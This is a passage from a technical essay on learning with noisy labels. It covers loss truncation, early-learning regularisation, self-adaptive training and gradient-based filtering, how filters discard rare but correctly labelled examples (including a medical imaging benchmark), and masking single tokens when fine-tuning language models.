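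With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, $L_q$ raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.1%, and truncation added only another 0.5 points. Truncation helped more when 40% of the labels in some classes were changed to one similar class. $L_q$ alone then reached 76.7%, below the 80.1% for cross-entropy, while the truncated loss reached 82.3%. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that networks put high confidence on wrong labels when two classes are very similar.

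#### Loss truncation for text

A text generator can learn to make up facts from references that contain them. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, classified 300 news headlines from a summarisation data set by hand. They found that 35% contained facts missing from the text to be summarised, such as the day of the week. The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the others. Their method has three steps:

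1. Train on all the data with the usual loss, which they call hotstarting.
2. Estimate the loss that a share $c$ of examples exceeds, using the 10,000 most recent examples.
3. Set the loss of every example above that value to zero, and keep updating the estimate.

Hotstarting is important because early losses give little information about which headlines are bad. It also lets the model learn grammar and style from headlines whose facts are wrong.

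Kang and Hashimoto motivate the method with a bound on the total variation distance, which measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's text from human text. It runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (always):

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\mathrm{ref}})^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\Vert\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the human one, and $p_t$ is the human one after dropping a share $c$. The KL term measures how badly the model fits the remaining text. Without truncation, this term is infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one reference. But the headline experiments used $c=0.6$, which makes $2c+c^2$ equal to 1.56. The left side never exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting.

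In the experiments, truncation scored 0.58 and ordinary training 0.55 on a scale where 1 means that nobody can tell the headlines from human ones. Truncation raised the quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 but lowered diversity from 0.98 to 0.88. Crowd workers also rated the factual accuracy of headlines from the truncated model at 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best alternative and 3.63 for human headlines. However, for this test the program also discarded the model's less probable outputs, so the higher rating cannot be attributed to truncation alone.

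If about 35% of the headlines are unsupported, dropping 60% of all headlines removes about 25 good ones from every 100, even with a perfect ranking. That may be acceptable for a large collection of similar headlines, but not for a small data set with rare cases.

*Error Norm Truncation* (2023) ranks text by the length of $p-e_y$ instead of by loss. Unlike loss, this length also depends on how the model spreads its probability over the other answers. In translation from English into four languages, dropping sentences by this length gave better results than dropping the same share by loss or at random, at every share tested. In the batch above, this method would rank the hairless cat (1.40) as more suspicious than the frog (1.17), as the mask does.

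### Pulling against a wrong label

A mask removes the pull of a wrong label. Early-learning regularisation adds a pull in the opposite direction, based on the model's own earlier predictions. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), keep a target $t$ for each example, which is a running average of past predictions, and minimise

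$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[-\log p_{i,y_i} + \lambda \log\big(1 - \langle p_i, t_i\rangle\big)\Big]$$

where $\langle p, t\rangle = \sum_k p_k t_k$ is large when the current prediction agrees with the target. The gradient at the logits is $p - e_y + \lambda g$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the formula for $g$ in the paper simplifies to

$$g_c = p_c\,\frac{\langle p,t\rangle - t_c}{1-\langle p,t\rangle}$$

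Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and the target is 0.9 and 0.1. Then $\langle p,t\rangle = 0.74$, and $g$ is −0.49 for "cat" and +0.49 for "dog". If the label is wrongly "dog", the ordinary gradient for the cat logit is +0.80, so a training step lowers that logit. Adding $\lambda g$ reduces the gradient to 0.31 when $\lambda=1$ and to zero when $\lambda$ is about 1.6. When $\lambda=3$, the gradient is −0.68, so the step raises the cat logit despite the label. If the label is correctly "cat", $\lambda=1$ changes the gradient from −0.20 to −0.69, so the step raises the cat logit more than it otherwise would.

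The extra term thus reduces the influence of wrong labels and increases that of correct ones. This addresses a weakness of small-loss selection, which keeps examples the model already fits, whose small gradients make learning slow. But if the target reflects earlier predictions that were wrong about a hard, correctly labeled example, the term counteracts the correct label.

Self-adaptive training changes the label itself. In Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, the target starts as the recorded label and stays there for 60 epochs. After that, each epoch moves it towards the prediction:

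$$t_i \leftarrow 0.9\,t_i + 0.1\,p_i$$

The loss on example $i$ is the cross-entropy between its target and the prediction, $\ell_i = -\sum_k t_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}$. Training minimises the weighted average of these losses, where the weight $w_i$ is the largest entry in the target.

If the model stays certain that a photograph labelled "dog" shows a cat, "cat" makes up most of the target after seven epochs, and "dog" falls below 10% after 22. The weight $w$ drops to about a half when the two labels have similar shares of the target, then rises again.

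After randomising 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that 94.6% of the final targets matched the original labels. Almost all of the benefit came from the moving average. Accuracy was 92.6% with both the moving average and the weights, 92.5% without the weights and 72.0% without the moving average. Starting the updates too early or too late also reduced accuracy, by about three points at epoch 20 and about four points at epoch 100. Networks around ten times smaller than usual did worse with this method than with ordinary training, because their predictions were too poor to learn from.

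The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks of the same design, in percent:

| Method | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% to a similar class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 53.8 | 80.1 |
| $L_q$ loss | 87.1 | 64.1 | 76.7 |
| Truncated $L_q$ loss | 87.6 | 67.9 | 82.3 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 89.2 | 73.9 | 90.1 |
| The same, with a cosine learning-rate schedule | 91.4 | 80.7 | 90.4 |
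| Self-adaptive training, with a cosine schedule | 92.6 | 78.6 | – |

The methods that use past predictions did best, but changing only the learning-rate schedule raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points under symmetric noise, so small differences between methods from different papers are weak evidence that one is better. Gains were smaller on real label errors. On a million clothing photographs from shopping sites, with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, early-learning regularisation raised accuracy from 69.1% to 72.9%.

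### Comparing an example with another batch

A wrong label can still help at some point in training. Sedova, Zellinger and Roth (2023), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal*, give the example of a review that calls a film "by no means great" but is labelled positive. Before a model has learned anything about sentiment, it can learn from this example that "great" is a positive word. The same label does harm later, when the model is learning about negation.

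Their method, AGRA, therefore tests whether an example pushes the model in the same direction as other data. For each training batch, it draws a second batch from the same data and computes that batch's combined gradient $G$. It then computes the gradient $g_i$ of each training example and keeps the example for this step only if

$$\frac{g_i \cdot G}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert} > 0$$

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. AGRA can optionally switch an example to a fixed alternative label, such as "not spam", if that label agrees better with the second batch.

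On YouTube comments, where 18.8% of the spam labels were wrong, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 93.9%, close to the 94.8% reached with correct labels. Across five text data sets, the average score was 67.7, compared with 60.4 without filtering and 63.4 with confident learning. Switching labels did not give the best result on either of the two data sets where Sedova and colleagues tried it.

AGRA often removed correct labels and kept wrong ones on the YouTube data, yet the model still did well. A filter's accuracy at finding label errors is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it helps training.

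The method needs a separate gradient for every example, which takes little computation for the simple linear classifiers in these experiments but a lot for a large network. The second batch also contains the same predictable errors as the first, so those errors seem to agree with the data. Rare classes can look like outliers, but sampling those classes more often for the second batch raised the score on text-message spam from 79.0 to 87.7.

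### How early mistakes harden

A masked example cannot correct the model. Suppose the model confidently classifies every correctly labelled hairless cat in the data as a dog. The mask removes all of these photographs, training on ordinary dogs keeps raising the probability the model gives "dog" for them, and the mask removes them again in the next epoch. The model's rising confidence looks like growing evidence against the labels, although it has learned nothing from those photographs.

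Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020), in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*, observed a similar loop in self-adaptive training. They trained networks on correctly labelled images of 4,500 aeroplanes and one car for every 9, 24 or 99 aeroplanes. Accuracy on cars was similar to that of ordinary training until epoch 60, when the method began to change the targets. Accuracy then fell, drastically at the two higher ratios. Chiu and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the majority", because the method treats the rare class as a set of label errors. A mask should do less damage, since it does not train the model to call the cars aeroplanes, but it would also withhold the labels that could correct the mistake.

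Deciding again at every step which examples to leave out fixes some of these mistakes. If the model disputes 15 of 20 hairless cats, it still trains on the other five, and the 15 return once their labels' probabilities pass the threshold. Re-evaluation also helps when random cropping or flipping makes an image hard to recognise in one epoch. It does not help if the model disputes all 20, or if the data contains only one hairless cat and no similar example that would raise its label's probability.

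Re-evaluation can also let wrong labels back into training. If the model's probability for a wrong label drifts above the threshold for one step, the label regains its full gradient, which pushes the probability higher still. The model may then memorise the label, and the mask will not exclude it again. Permanent removal prevents this but makes mistaken flags impossible to correct.

Judging an example by the model's predictions over many epochs can reduce the leak. Moturu and colleagues compared scores for finding wrong labels on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. Between epochs 3 and 10, the AUC of the length of $p-e_y$ fell from 0.92 to 0.76. The AUC of a score that averages the label's lead over the best other class across epochs only fell from 0.97 to 0.96. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) similarly found that counting how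 often the model's past predictions differed from the label still helped identify wrong labels after the current loss had stopped being useful. But scores that include early epochs also penalize examples that the model was slow to learn.

Masked examples have to return to training sometimes to break the loop. Xia and colleagues lift their cutoff at regular intervals and train on every example, giving smaller weights to those with high losses. On photographs of house numbers with 45% of labels moved to the next class, their method reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for Co-teaching and 71.0% for ordinary training. Their method also weights the examples it keeps, so these results do not show how much bringing back masked examples helped. A simpler version would train on each flagged example with a probability of 10%. On average this equals a soft weight of 0.1, so it would also let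 in some wrong labels.

### Dropping the example or correcting the label

Dropping an example with a wrong label also discards its input, which may still be useful. A mislabelled photograph of a cat can be used for training once its label is corrected, and keeping it is especially important if the data set has few like it. Guo (2023), in *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning*, gives this reason for keeping the input and correcting the label.

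Experiments with random errors support relabelling, even when the model supplies the new labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, self-adaptive training reached 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the abstaining classifier that Thulasidasan and colleagues used to discard examples. At 80% noise, the figures were 78.6% and 74.8%.

But relabelling needs stronger evidence than masking. The label may be wrong without the model's answer being right, since both can be wrong. Let $s$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct, and let $a$ and $b$ be, as before, the harm from a wrong label and the benefit of a correct one. Relabelling gives an expected benefit of $sb-(1-s)a$, while masking gives zero, so relabelling is better than masking when

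$$s > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a wrong label does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, masking is better than keeping the label once the label is more than 20% likely to be wrong. At that ratio, relabelling is better than masking only if the model's answer is more than 80% likely to be right. Relabelling is better than keeping the label whenever the model's answer is more likely to be right than the label is. The benefit of relabelling may be smaller in practice, because the model learns little from a label it already predicts.

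Having a person review the flagged examples can avoid much of this risk. Guo's procedure is to train a model, have annotators check every example where the model disagrees with the label, retrain on the corrected data and repeat. On a text classification task, the share of predictions that people judged correct rose from 88.0% to 97.2% after one round and 97.5% after two. The annotators saw both the old label and the model's answer, which saves time but may bias them towards the model's answer. It is safer to hide both, at least for a sample.

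Checking the flagged examples is often manageable. If a model flags 5% of 50,000 examples and each check takes 30 seconds, the work takes about 21 hours. When that is too much, people can start with rare classes and with examples logged as masked in most epochs, while the mask keeps the rest out of training.

Annotators can't check some labels. When the task is to predict whether a user will click on an item, an annotator can't tell whether a recorded click was accidental, so Guo drops the disputed examples instead.

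## Keeping hard examples whose labels are right

A filter is more likely to drop a correctly labeled example when it is a rare case, and few similar examples then remain to make up for the loss.

### Why a rare example can look like an error

Suppose a collection of 7,000 skin photographs covers seven classes, with 5,000 pictures of moles and only 80 of one rare growth. Annotators mislabel 20% of every class and pick the wrong labels at random. Of the 80 pictures of the rare growth, 64 are labelled correctly. But about 167 pictures of moles and 64 from the other five classes also get that label, so only 64 of the 295 pictures labelled as the rare growth (22%) show one.

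Early in training, the gradients from those 295 labels often conflict, because most of the pictures show something else. The 64 correct ones share a pattern, but they make up less than 1% of the data, and 4,000 correctly labelled moles raise the probability of "mole" for anything that looks like one. So for a while the model may assign "mole" a probability close to 1 when the picture shows a rare growth, and the masking rule then flags the correct label. A filter that starts at this point removes the examples the model needs, and the feedback loop described earlier keeps them out.

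Unusual members of large classes have the same problem. A data set may contain thousands of cats but only three hairless ones, and the size of the "cat" class does not show this.

### The long-tail argument

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that rare examples matter because, although each one has little effect, together they can make up a large part of the data. Suppose 50,000 training photographs include 5,000 kinds of object that appear once each, and each kind really has a frequency of 1 in 50,000. These kinds will make up 10% of future photographs, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses 10 percentage points of accuracy.

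Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, restates Feldman's result as a lower bound on the expected error:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \sum_{l} \tau_l \sum_{x \text{ seen } l \text{ times}} P[h(x) \neq y]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's answer, and $\tau_l$ is the expected true frequency of an input that appeared $l$ times among $n$ training examples:

$$\tau_l = \frac{E[\alpha^{l+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-l}]}{E[\alpha^{l}(1-\alpha)^{n-l}]}$$

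The average is over the possible frequencies $\alpha$ of an input. The learner can't tell whether an input that appeared once is an outlier that will never recur or belongs to a group that will appear about once in every $n$ new examples. If such groups make up a substantial share of the data, $\tau_1$ is at least of order $1/n$, so ignoring inputs seen only once makes the learner noticeably less accurate.

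The theory treats inputs as unrelated, so knowing the answer for one doesn't help with another. Real models can often recognise an unusual cat because it resembles other cats, so the loss is smaller than in the example above.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang then tested the idea on image data sets. They measured how much a model's success on a training example depends on that example being in the training set:

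$$\text{mem}_i = P[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - P[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

An example's memorisation value is 0.8 if a model predicts its label 90% of the time after training with it and 10% of the time after training without it. Removing examples with high values lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so memorisation can help a model with new data. But a hairless cat labelled "cat" and an ordinary cat labelled "dog" can both score 0.8, so the measure doesn't show which examples to keep.

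### Why treatments for noise fail more often on rare inputs

Liu asks what happens to inputs of different frequencies when the labels are noisy. One of the treatments in the analysis is loss correction, which uses known noise rates to undo the errors on average. With two classes that have the same error rate $e$, a model that memorises its training data ends up giving the true class a probability of

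$$\frac{s-e}{1-2e}$$

where $s$ is the share of an input's recorded labels that are right. The result is capped at 0 and 1. Suppose the noise rate is 20% and three near-identical photographs have two correct labels and one wrong one. The correction raises the probability of the true class from 0.67 to 0.78. If two of the three labels are wrong, it lowers the probability from 0.33 to 0.22. The treatment strengthens whichever label is in the majority, so it helps only when the majority is right.

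As with the nearest neighbours earlier, the chance that most labels are wrong falls as the number of similar examples grows:

| Similar examples | 20% of labels wrong | 40% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 11 | 1% | 25% |
| 101 | Almost 0% | 2% |

Liu notes that annotators may also mislabel rare inputs more often, so these inputs may be affected in two ways. Errors on frequent inputs do more harm in total, but they are easier to correct because many other labels contradict them.

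Liu finds the same weakness in peer loss, a method that subtracts the loss on a randomly paired input and label. Peer loss pushes the model towards certainty, and with few examples this may be certainty in the wrong answer. Label smoothing, which mixes each label with a small equal probability for every class, leaves the model less certain. It does worse than loss correction when most of an input's labels are right and better when most are wrong. Liu concludes that frequent and rare inputs may need different treatments.

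The analysis doesn't cover gradient masks. But a mask also removes minority labels and makes the model more certain of the majority answer, so there is good reason to expect the same pattern.

### Whole classes lost in a medical benchmark

The best evidence on small classes comes from Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. They compared ten methods with ordinary training on seven data sets, including tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They tested symmetric noise, instance-dependent noise and the errors already present in clinical labels.

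To make instance-dependent errors plausible, they trained a classifier on clean images and drew each wrong label from its probabilities for the classes other than the true one. The table shows test accuracy in percent on skin lesions with this noise. "Validation" is the accuracy at the epoch that scored highest on noisy validation labels, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Method | 20% noise, validation | 20% noise, final | 50% noise, validation | 50% noise, final |
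|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6 | 80.0 | 66.5 | 55.4 |
| CDR | 82.1 | 82.0 | 67.1 | 57.8 |
| Co-teaching | 74.0 | 73.1 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| DISC | 80.3 | 79.5 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| DivideMix | 72.4 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

CDR keeps every example but restricts which of the network's weights can fit the noise. The three methods below it in the table select examples by loss or confidence, and all three did worse than ordinary training at 20% noise. At 50% noise they did much better by the end of training, when the ordinary model had memorised many wrong labels. But most of that advantage disappears if ordinary training stops at the best validation epoch, and Co-teaching's disappears entirely.

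Ma and colleagues looked at the 20% setting class by class to find out why. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class, but in two of the seven classes it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. The correct labels in these two classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the data set, so no single loss threshold could have kept them without also keeping most of the wrong labels.

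DISC, which sets a separate confidence threshold for each image, discarded every correctly labelled image in one of the two classes. The model had fitted some wrong labels early, which reduced its confidence in the correct ones. Although DISC had stopped learning that class, its overall accuracy was still 79.5% because it did best of all on the largest class, where it also corrected many wrong labels.

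Skin lesions might be difficult for reasons other than class imbalance, so Ma and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They took a fairly balanced set of tissue slides with nine classes and removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. With 20% label noise on the balanced set, Co-teaching, DISC and CDR all beat ordinary training in every class. On the imbalanced set, Co-teaching and DISC still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training (87.6% and 88.2%, against 82.5%) but did worse on the small classes. CDR still improved every class. This is strong evidence that imbalance causes the harm to small classes, and that overall accuracy can rise despite it.

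Clinical labels gave similar results. On retinal photographs labelled by community health workers, Co-teaching's final accuracy was 38.3%, against 46.4% for ordinary training. It failed completely on the two most severe of the five grades, which run from a normal retina to proliferative disease.

### Ways to tell hard examples from wrong labels

A hard example with a correct label can have the same loss as a mislabeled example at a given point in training. Several methods therefore use other evidence, such as which examples it resembles or how the model's predictions for it change during training.

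#### Distance to the centre of the class

A rare cat still shares some features with other cats, whereas a dog labelled "cat" mostly looks like other dogs. In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) use this difference to tell the two apart. When training accuracy first reaches 50%, they measure how far the network's internal representation of each image is from the average for all images with the same recorded label. They combine this distance with the share of epochs in which the network predicted that label. They then use a statistical model to sort the images into three clusters, and remove the cluster where distances are large and the network rarely predicted the recorded label.

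To test this, they needed to know which examples were hard, so they made some of the 200 classes in a set of small photographs harder by removing images. The hardest classes kept only a sixteenth of their images. They also changed 20% of the labels. In the table, "hard examples" are correctly labelled images from the hardest classes.

| What the filter uses | Wrong labels caught | Hard examples kept | Test accuracy |
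|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, threshold at the median | 69% | 3% | 25.8% |
| Share of epochs predicting the label, threshold at the median | 88% | 0.3% | 25.3% |
| Loss, two fitted clusters | 10% | 57% | 31.1% |
| Loss summed over training, fitted clusters | 52% | 12% | 30.3% |
| Distance to the centre and share of epochs | 46% | 61% | 34.9% |

The filters with a threshold at the median discard half the data by design, which is far too much when 20% of labels are wrong. Even so, discarding half the images at random would have kept about half the hard ones, not 3%. The distance filter gave the best accuracy even though it missed more than half the errors. The comparison includes no figure for training on all the data, so it shows which filter is best but not whether filtering helped.

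Forouzesh and Thiran also tried other kinds of hardness. When they moved images closer to another class, summing the loss over training worked slightly better than the distance measure (50.7% against 49.8%). On CIFAR-10N's human labels, the distance measure reached 89.9%, compared with 89.4% for the next best method and 85.5% for the median loss. On animal photographs with real errors, it beat the next best method by only 0.05 points.

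The measure's weakness is that the centre depends on the recorded labels. In the skin example, 78% of the pictures with the rare label show something else, so their average may resemble a mole more than the rare growth. A correctly labelled picture can also lie far from the centre, as a hairless cat might in a class of mostly furry cats.

#### The trend of confidence in the label

The probability of a correct label may be low but rising. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* records the gap between the label's probability and that of every other class $c$ after each epoch $t$:

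$$d_c(t) = p_y(t) - p_c(t)$$

If all the gaps tend to rise, the method treats the label as correct. Suppose the probability of "dog" for a hard photograph of a dog rises from 0.05 to 0.25 while the probability of "cat" falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The gap, "dog" minus "cat", rises from −0.55 to −0.25, although "cat" is still the top answer. For a cat wrongly labelled "dog", the probability of "dog" might rise from 0.05 to 0.10 while that of "cat" rises from 0.50 to 0.70, so the gap falls from −0.45 to −0.60.

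The method uses the Mann–Kendall test to decide whether a gap is rising. The test compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later value is higher. After 30 epochs there are 435 pairs, and at least 284 must show a rise for the gap to count as rising at the 1% significance level the paper uses. The test ignores the size of each change, so one erratic epoch has little effect.

The program trains on every example that either the trend test or an ordinary filter accepts, so the method can only add to the examples the filter keeps. The paper added it to a filter that fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the examples in the lower one. On CIFAR-100, the share of correctly labeled examples kept rose from 69% to 82% on average. Accuracy over eight settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose from 76.9% to 78.5%. The largest gain, from 65.3% to 68.8%, came on CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels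 changed to a similar class. Gains were much smaller with some stronger methods and on Food-101N, where DISC improved from 87.3% to 87.5%.

The test needs little computation, but storing 100 probabilities for each of 50,000 images over 30 epochs takes about 600 megabytes. The test also has to run early, because the gaps for wrong labels rise too once the model begins to memorise them. The method assumes that correct labels outnumber each kind of wrong label among similar inputs, so it would still leave out the two correctly labelled piglets in the earlier example.

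#### Giving rarely selected examples another try

A high loss may only mean that a filter has never let the model learn from the example. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, therefore rank examples by their past losses minus a bonus for those the filter has rarely selected. In simplified form, one version of their score at step $t$ is

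$$\text{score} = \bar{\ell} - C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4t)}{n_t}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss after removing outliers, $n_t$ is how often the filter has selected the example, and $C$ controls the size of the bonus. The filter keeps the lowest scores. With $t=10$ and $C=0.5$, an example with an average loss of 2.0 that the filter has selected once scores 1.04. An example with an average loss of 1.5 and ten selections scores 1.20, so the filter now prefers the first. If the loss falls after this trial, the label was probably hard rather than wrong. If it stays high, the bonus shrinks and the filter drops the example again.

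They tested this on handwritten digits after removing 99% of the images of 0 to 4. When 10% of labels were changed to particular wrong classes, their method was nearly 30 percentage points more accurate than the other selection methods. On clothing images thinned in a similar way, it led by about 5 points. The rare digits made up about 1% of the training images, 0.6% of the labels this method selected and 0.09% of those Co-teaching selected. The count includes images wrongly labeled as a rare digit, so some of the difference between the methods may be errors.

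The benefit seems to depend on the imbalance. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* reports that the same method averaged 75.8% on balanced data, while Co-teaching averaged 76.0%. Choosing $C$ is also difficult. A large bonus brings back many wrong labels, so Xia and colleagues start with a small one.

#### Entropy combined with agreement

Entropy alone does not separate a hard mole from a mislabelled one, as the skin-lesion study mentioned earlier found. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* therefore gives entropy a sign and adds it up over all epochs:

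$$S = \sum_{t} s_t\, H(p_t)$$

The sign $s_t$ is $+1$ when the model's top answer matches the label and $-1$ when it doesn't. A hard example with a correct label usually adds negative values to its total at first and positive ones later, while the total for a mislabeled example tends to keep falling. To set a threshold, the method moves some training images to an invented class, so that their labels are certainly wrong, and uses their average score as the threshold.

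In the test on skin lesions, 20% of the images were given plausible wrong labels. The signed sum had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 59%. The unsigned sum and the signed entropy of the last epoch alone both scored 45%, so the sign and the sum over time both matter. On CIFAR-100N's human labels, the signed sum scored 81%, two points above the next best method. The 59% score on skin lesions still means many mistakes, since 41% of the flagged labels are correct if precision and recall are equal.

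The score is also poorly suited to a mask based on confident disagreement. A label that the model disputes with an entropy of 0.08 in each of ten epochs gets a total of −0.8. With a hard example whose label is correct, the model might disagree in five epochs with an entropy of 1.5 and agree in five with an entropy of 0.5, for a total of −5. The score would rank this correct label as more suspicious than the confidently disputed one. Anyone using the masking rule should therefore also check how often the model agrees with the label and whether agreement becomes more common.

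#### Forgetting and reducible loss

Another measure, from Maini and colleagues, uses the order in which a model forgets examples. The model first learns one half of the data, including its wrong labels, and then trains only on the other half. It tends to forget wrong labels quickly, because the new data contain many similar examples that contradict them. It forgets the correct labels of rare examples more slowly, because few of the new examples resemble them. The method requires a second stage of training, and it may fail for a rare growth that looks like thousands of moles.

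Mindermann and colleagues subtract the loss of a reference model trained on separate data from the loss of the current model. The difference estimates how much of the loss further training could remove. Suppose the current model gives a label a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. If the reference model gives it 0.5, its loss is 0.7 and the difference is 3.9, so the example is hard but learnable. If the reference model also gives it 0.01, the difference is zero and the label looks wrong. But the difference is also zero for a correct label if the reference model's training data contained nothing like the example. And if the same annotators labeled the separate data, the reference model can learn their predictable errors, which makes examples with those errors look worth learning.

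### Safeguards for small classes and what they cost

None of these measures is reliable enough to use alone on a class with a few dozen examples. Simple limits on the filter can prevent the worst losses of correctly labeled examples, but they also keep wrongly labeled ones.

#### Thresholds for each class

Models are usually less confident about small classes, so one threshold for all classes removes too many of their examples. Ma and colleagues vary the confidence that a label needs according to the logarithm of the class size $n_k$:

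$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\text{small}} + (\lambda_{\text{large}} - \lambda_{\text{small}})\,\frac{\log(n_k/n_{\min})}{\log(n_{\max}/n_{\min})}$$

The formula printed in their paper has the two limits reversed, so this version swaps them. With limits of 0.5 and 0.9, classes of 50, 500 and 5,000 images get thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The equivalent for a mask is to require a lower label probability before masking an example from a small class, such as 0.001 instead of 0.01.

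They added these thresholds to DISC along with label smoothing and an extra loss term. Final accuracy rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on the health workers' retinal labels, from 54.0% to 68.5% on a second retinal set and from 31.4% to 40.7% on chest X-rays. They didn't test the thresholds separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them. On the first set, ordinary training, when stopped at the best validation epoch, did slightly better than the improved DISC (59.4% against 58.2%).

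A lenient threshold lets in many wrong labels if most of the labels in a small class are wrong. If the ordinary threshold masks 80% of the wrong labels and 70% of the correct ones among the 295 pictures labelled as the rare growth, 46 wrong labels and 19 correct ones remain. If a more lenient threshold masks 40% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones, 139 and 51 remain. The change keeps 32 more correct labels and 93 more wrong ones, so it helps only if a correct label does about three times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

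Class thresholds also don't protect the hairless cats, which belong to a large class. A practitioner can protect them by dividing each class into clusters, as in the expert check described earlier, and setting a threshold for each cluster.

#### A minimum kept from each class

Keeping a minimum number of examples with each label prevents what happened in the skin-lesion benchmark, where Co-teaching discarded every correct label in two classes. For example, the program might always train on at least half of the examples with each label, choosing those whose labels have the highest predicted probability. It should apply the minimum over a whole epoch rather than to each batch, because a batch of 128 would contain only about five pictures with the rare label, and on average only about one of those would be labeled correctly.

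For the 295 pictures, a minimum of half means keeping 148. Only 64 have the right label, so 84 of those kept would be mislabeled even if the model ranked them perfectly, and about 116 if the ranking were no better than chance. It is better to check a sample from each label by hand and set the minimum near the share that is correct, which is 22% here. But with a minimum of 64 pictures, a poor ranking could still lose most of the correct ones.

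#### Human review of rare cases

Small classes take the least time to check completely. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 295 pictures takes about two and a half hours. A reviewer who can recognise the growth would confirm 64 labels and correct the other 231, so if the rare examples are mislabelled, the review improves the data. The 16 rare growths that annotators gave other labels are harder to find, but the reviewer can look for them among the disputed examples where the model's top answer is the rare growth.

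Pictures waiting for review can be either masked or used for training. With 78% of the labels wrong, the rule given earlier favours masking unless a correct label does more than 3.6 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. If a checked sample shows that most labels in a small class are right, it makes sense to keep training on that class's disputed pictures until they are reviewed.

The reviewer also needs more expertise than the original annotators, who may simply confirm their own mistakes.

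## Masking single tokens when fine-tuning a language model

A program can also mask part of a training example. A language model predicts its training text one token at a time, so each token has its own loss. The program can set some of these losses to zero and still train on the other tokens.

### Each token as a label

Supervised fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on a smaller set of questions with reference answers, written by people or by another model. At each position $t$, the model receives the question $x$ and the reference tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, and predicts the next token. The reference token $y_t$ is the label, and the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens. The loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is

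$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A model can confidently predict a different token from the one in a reference answer for several reasons. The answer might contain an error, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. It might differ in style, such as beginning a step with "Hence" where the model would almost always write "So". Or it might contain new knowledge, such as a product's new name when the model has learned only the old one. The token's probability and the entropy of the model's prediction can be the same in all three cases. Masking the token helps when it is an error, matters little when it is a difference in style, and defeats the purpose of the training when it is new knowledge.

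The earlier formula for the probability of a label error assumes that each input has one true class, but a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways. *LP-SFT* (2026) criticises cross-entropy for pushing all the probability onto the reference token even when others are equally plausible.

Many surprising tokens are clearly not errors. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined the 10% of tokens with the highest loss in long worked solutions. The most frequent were words that steer the reasoning from one step to the next, not parts of the calculations. Diao and colleagues found that the tokens a model confidently disputed were mostly specific names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise. A name like "Jayden" is hardly a mistake, since the characters in a word problem need names. The term "noisy token" can also mislead, because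 *Token Cleaning* (2025) uses it for uninformative tokens, such as parts of common phrases the model already knows.

A token mask also works poorly for removing faulty reasoning. Suppose a reference answer contains "17 + 25 = 32, so the total is 32". The model predicts 42 instead of the first 32, so the mask removes that 32 from the loss. But the first 32 stays in the context and makes the second one probable, so the mask keeps the second and the model trains on it. It is safer to drop the whole answer, as loss truncation does with headlines.

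### Confident conflicts and forgetting

Fine-tuning on one subject often makes a model worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, tends to cause less forgetting. To find out why, Diao and colleagues compared the tokens in the two kinds of training data. When the model had written the answers itself, nearly every token either had a high probability or came at a position with high entropy. The reference answers used for fine-tuning also contained a cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy, which they call *confident conflicts*. In their example, the model is about to write "ball" and the reference has "truncated icosahedron".

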